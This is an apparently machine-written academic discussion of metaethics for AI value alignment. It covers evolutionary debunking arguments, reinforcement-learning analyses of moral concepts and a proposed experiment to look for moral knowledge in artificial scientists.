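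Language models could still help people use the method. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that models could compare principles, produce counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgements, though it warns that fluent language doesn't prove that a model is morally reliable. For instance, a model could have suggested the case of the confused man, and we could have judged whether it was a good counterexample without relying on the model's own moral opinions.

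### Do moral judgements track moral facts?

We trust a thermometer partly because we know how it works. Heat makes the liquid expand, so the reading depends on the temperature. If we knew that people's moral judgements depended on moral facts in a similar way, we would have a reason to trust them that wasn't itself a moral judgement. Naturalists hope to provide such a reason, for example by showing that what people want when they're informed reflects their interests. Sharon Street argues that evolution creates a problem for anyone who thinks the moral facts are independent of our attitudes.

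Her argument, in Street (2006), *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value.
2. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, then either selection tended to push us towards those truths or it didn't.
3. If it didn't, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were mostly correct.
4. If it did, there must be some explanation of why recognising moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce.
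5. A simpler explanation is that certain values helped them to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Parents who cared about their children, for instance, had more surviving descendants.
6. Therefore realists have no good account of how our values came to match independent moral truths.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the force of debunking arguments with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true (one species of baobab is native to Australia), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, a debunking argument removes our grounds for thinking that we can tell whether the nurse acted wrongly, without showing that the nurse did.

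Training would pass this problem on to a value function. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems can absorb evolved moral values from human writing and human feedback. It also suggests that AI systems might evolve to share some of our values if they face similar pressures. That would be evidence that the values are useful to many kinds of agent, but Street's fifth premise already explains why useful values spread without assuming that they are correct.

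#### Why the argument matters beyond realism

Street concludes that we should reject realism. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that the two match, because evolution shaped the truths by shaping the attitudes. A developer who rejects realism might therefore seem to have nothing to worry about.

Dale and Saad argue that facts about evolution can count against moral beliefs even if constructivism is true. On one constructivist view, moral truths are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. If someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if he knew how it evolved, then the facts about its evolution are evidence that it is false. Expressivists who want to talk about moral truth and error as realists do may also face the realists' problem.

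Debunking arguments matter whatever a developer wants her system to follow. If she wants it to do what people prefer, they may prefer it to consider the best evidence about where their values came from. If she wants it to follow a fair procedure, she may have to exclude preferences that come from an evolved hostility to outsiders. If she wants it to follow the correct moral theory, debunking arguments may change which theories she should be confident in. Dale and Saad add that an argument can matter in these ways even if it is unsound, since a reasonable person may be unsure whether it is sound.

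Dale and Saad doubt that ordinary human feedback would teach a system to respond well to debunking arguments. We wouldn't base an important decision on how an untrained adult reacted to such an argument, and experts disagree with each other. A system might also apply a debunking argument to its own values, since its developers gave it those values for their own purposes. Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, provided people can correct it later.

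#### Whose justification it damages, and the main replies

The argument is most damaging to non-naturalists, including the brutalists. If moral facts have no effects, they can't have influenced which of our ancestors survived, so non-naturalists can't say that selection favoured people who noticed them. The argument doesn't threaten error theorists, since they already think that our moral judgements are false.

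Naturalists are in a better position. If goodness is Boyd's cluster of human needs, people who noticed what met those needs may well have had more surviving children. But selection favours having descendants, which isn't the same as meeting everyone's needs, and it may have made us care too little about strangers. Naturalists should therefore expect our judgements to be more reliable about some things than others.

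Realists can reply that selection did favour people who recognised moral truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that this is less implausible than most philosophers assume and that the three main objections to it fail. If he is right, the fourth premise is no threat. A developer would still need evidence that selection favoured true judgements about the kind of case she is working on, since it might have favoured true judgements about cruelty to children but not about patients who refuse treatment.

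Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that Street's dilemma doesn't add to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. If pain is usually bad, then selection moved our values in the right direction by making us dislike pain, though not because pain is bad. If pain isn't usually bad, our values may be badly wrong, and realists can accept that selection distorted them.

That may be enough to defend realism, but it doesn't help us test a value function, because the community that despises left-handed people could argue the same way that if left-handers are unclean, its upbringing pushed it in the right direction. We wanted a reason to trust our judgements that such a community couldn't also give for its own.

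*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) reports a third reply, that the argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief. Evolution shaped our sense that paw prints are a reason to believe a lion is near, but it seems absurd that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street can point out that people who ignored paw prints got eaten, so selection favoured habits that led to true beliefs about lions. This explains why those habits are reliable without assuming any facts about reasons. We have no similar explanation of why moral judgements would be reliable unless we already accept some form of naturalism.

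The argument seems most useful when it targets particular values. Dale and Saad list attempts to debunk our attitudes to retribution, other species and our own interests. Evolution could easily have produced the belief that a stranger matters less because he belongs to another group, whether or not it was true. A developer could reasonably give such beliefs less weight without rejecting every moral judgement in her data. She would rely on her other moral judgements to do this, much as people use some of their memories to correct others.

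### Correct scores for irrelevant reasons

Even if we knew a function's verdicts were correct, we might not have reason to trust it on new cases. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone deciding whether to donate to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying is a good reason to donate. Someone who donates because most of the doctors have brown eyes does the right thing, but for a bad reason. She might also donate to a useless charity whose staff have brown eyes.

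They ask which parts of a reinforcement learner could correspond to these different moral ideas. A reinforcement learner tries actions in various situations and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward. Their analysis gives these answers:

| Part of the learner | Good or bad? | Right or wrong? | A reason for or against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a situation | Yes | Yes | No |
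| A policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward | Yes | No | Yes |

A reward comes in degrees, so it can't represent rightness. An action can be right because it belongs to the best policy, even if its immediate reward is negative. For example, the nurse might lose a point for missing the coffee while following the policy with the highest overall reward. Knoks and Slavkovik are less comfortable with treating rewards as reasons, because a single number can't represent different reasons separately.

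Some researchers give each value its own reward and rank the values in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik think this is an improvement, but object that the importance of a consideration can change with the situation. A child's welfare outweighs a promise to meet for dinner when the child is drowning, but might not when the child only wants ice cream.

Their analysis defines what "right" would mean given a moral reward function, but doesn't show whether we have the correct one. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment called "Cake or Death", in which a machine that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them learns to ask first. In one of the possible situations, the experiment's "true" ethical function gives a higher reward for killing three people, so killing them is right relative to that function. The machine has learned the best policy by that standard,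 but most of us would say that something has gone badly wrong.

We can partly test whether a value function relies on irrelevant reasons by changing one feature at a time. The score shouldn't change when the nurse's coat changes from blue to green, but it should change when the man refuses. This test also relies on moral judgement, because we have to decide which features matter. But we can be much more confident that the colour of a coat is irrelevant than that any particular weight for a refusal is correct.

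### Campolo's proposed experiment

All these tests begin with human judgements. Michele Campolo, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed looking for moral knowledge without starting from those judgements. Developers would build an artificial scientist, free of human emotions and biases, and let it study the world. They would then inspect what it had learned. If they found something like "pain is bad", Campolo thinks this would support the view that we can discover moral facts as we discover scientific ones. If they found no moral claims, or only a summary of human preferences, that view would lose credibility. Researchers could repeat the experiment with different designs, whereas they can't rerun human history.

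Suppose researchers find that a machine has learned "pain is bad". If it was trained on human books, it may have copied the claim from them. Lu argues that the ethics of current AI systems reflects the principles of the people who design and train them, so the result might only be evidence of those people's principles. Researchers could remove all moral language from the training data, though this would be hard to do thoroughly. The machine might then learn that animals avoid pain and that pain disrupts their lives. But its internal states wouldn't have English labels, so somebody would have to decide whether one of them meant "bad" or only "what animals avoid". A naturalist who identifies badness with some such property would translate the state as "bad", while a non-naturalist would not.

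Finding no moral claims wouldn't settle much either. A chemist could know everything about H₂O without having the word "water", and a synthetic naturalist can say that the machine's findings similarly describe goodness in full without using moral terms. A non-naturalist would expect the machine to find no moral claims, because they think science alone can't discover moral facts. If the machine found only a summary of preferences, Railton might ask whether they were informed preferences, because he thinks a person's good consists in something close to those.

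The most interesting result would be if many machines, with different designs and no access to human moral opinions, started helping others even when it left them worse off, and gave similar reasons for doing so. This would be hard to explain by human evolution or copying. It would count against the view that such concern depends on human emotions, and realists could reasonably find it somewhat encouraging. But the machines might agree because cooperation is useful to them, or because their designs share a flaw. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to vary the designs and the rewards for cooperation.

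Lu compares a machine with its own ethics to AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading players of the board game Go. Professional players later studied and adopted some of its moves. They had good reason to take even strange moves seriously, because AlphaGo won its games. If a machine proposed a new principle about patients who refuse help, we would have no equivalent of winning to test it by. We would have to judge the principle by the arguments for it and by how well it fitted our other beliefs.
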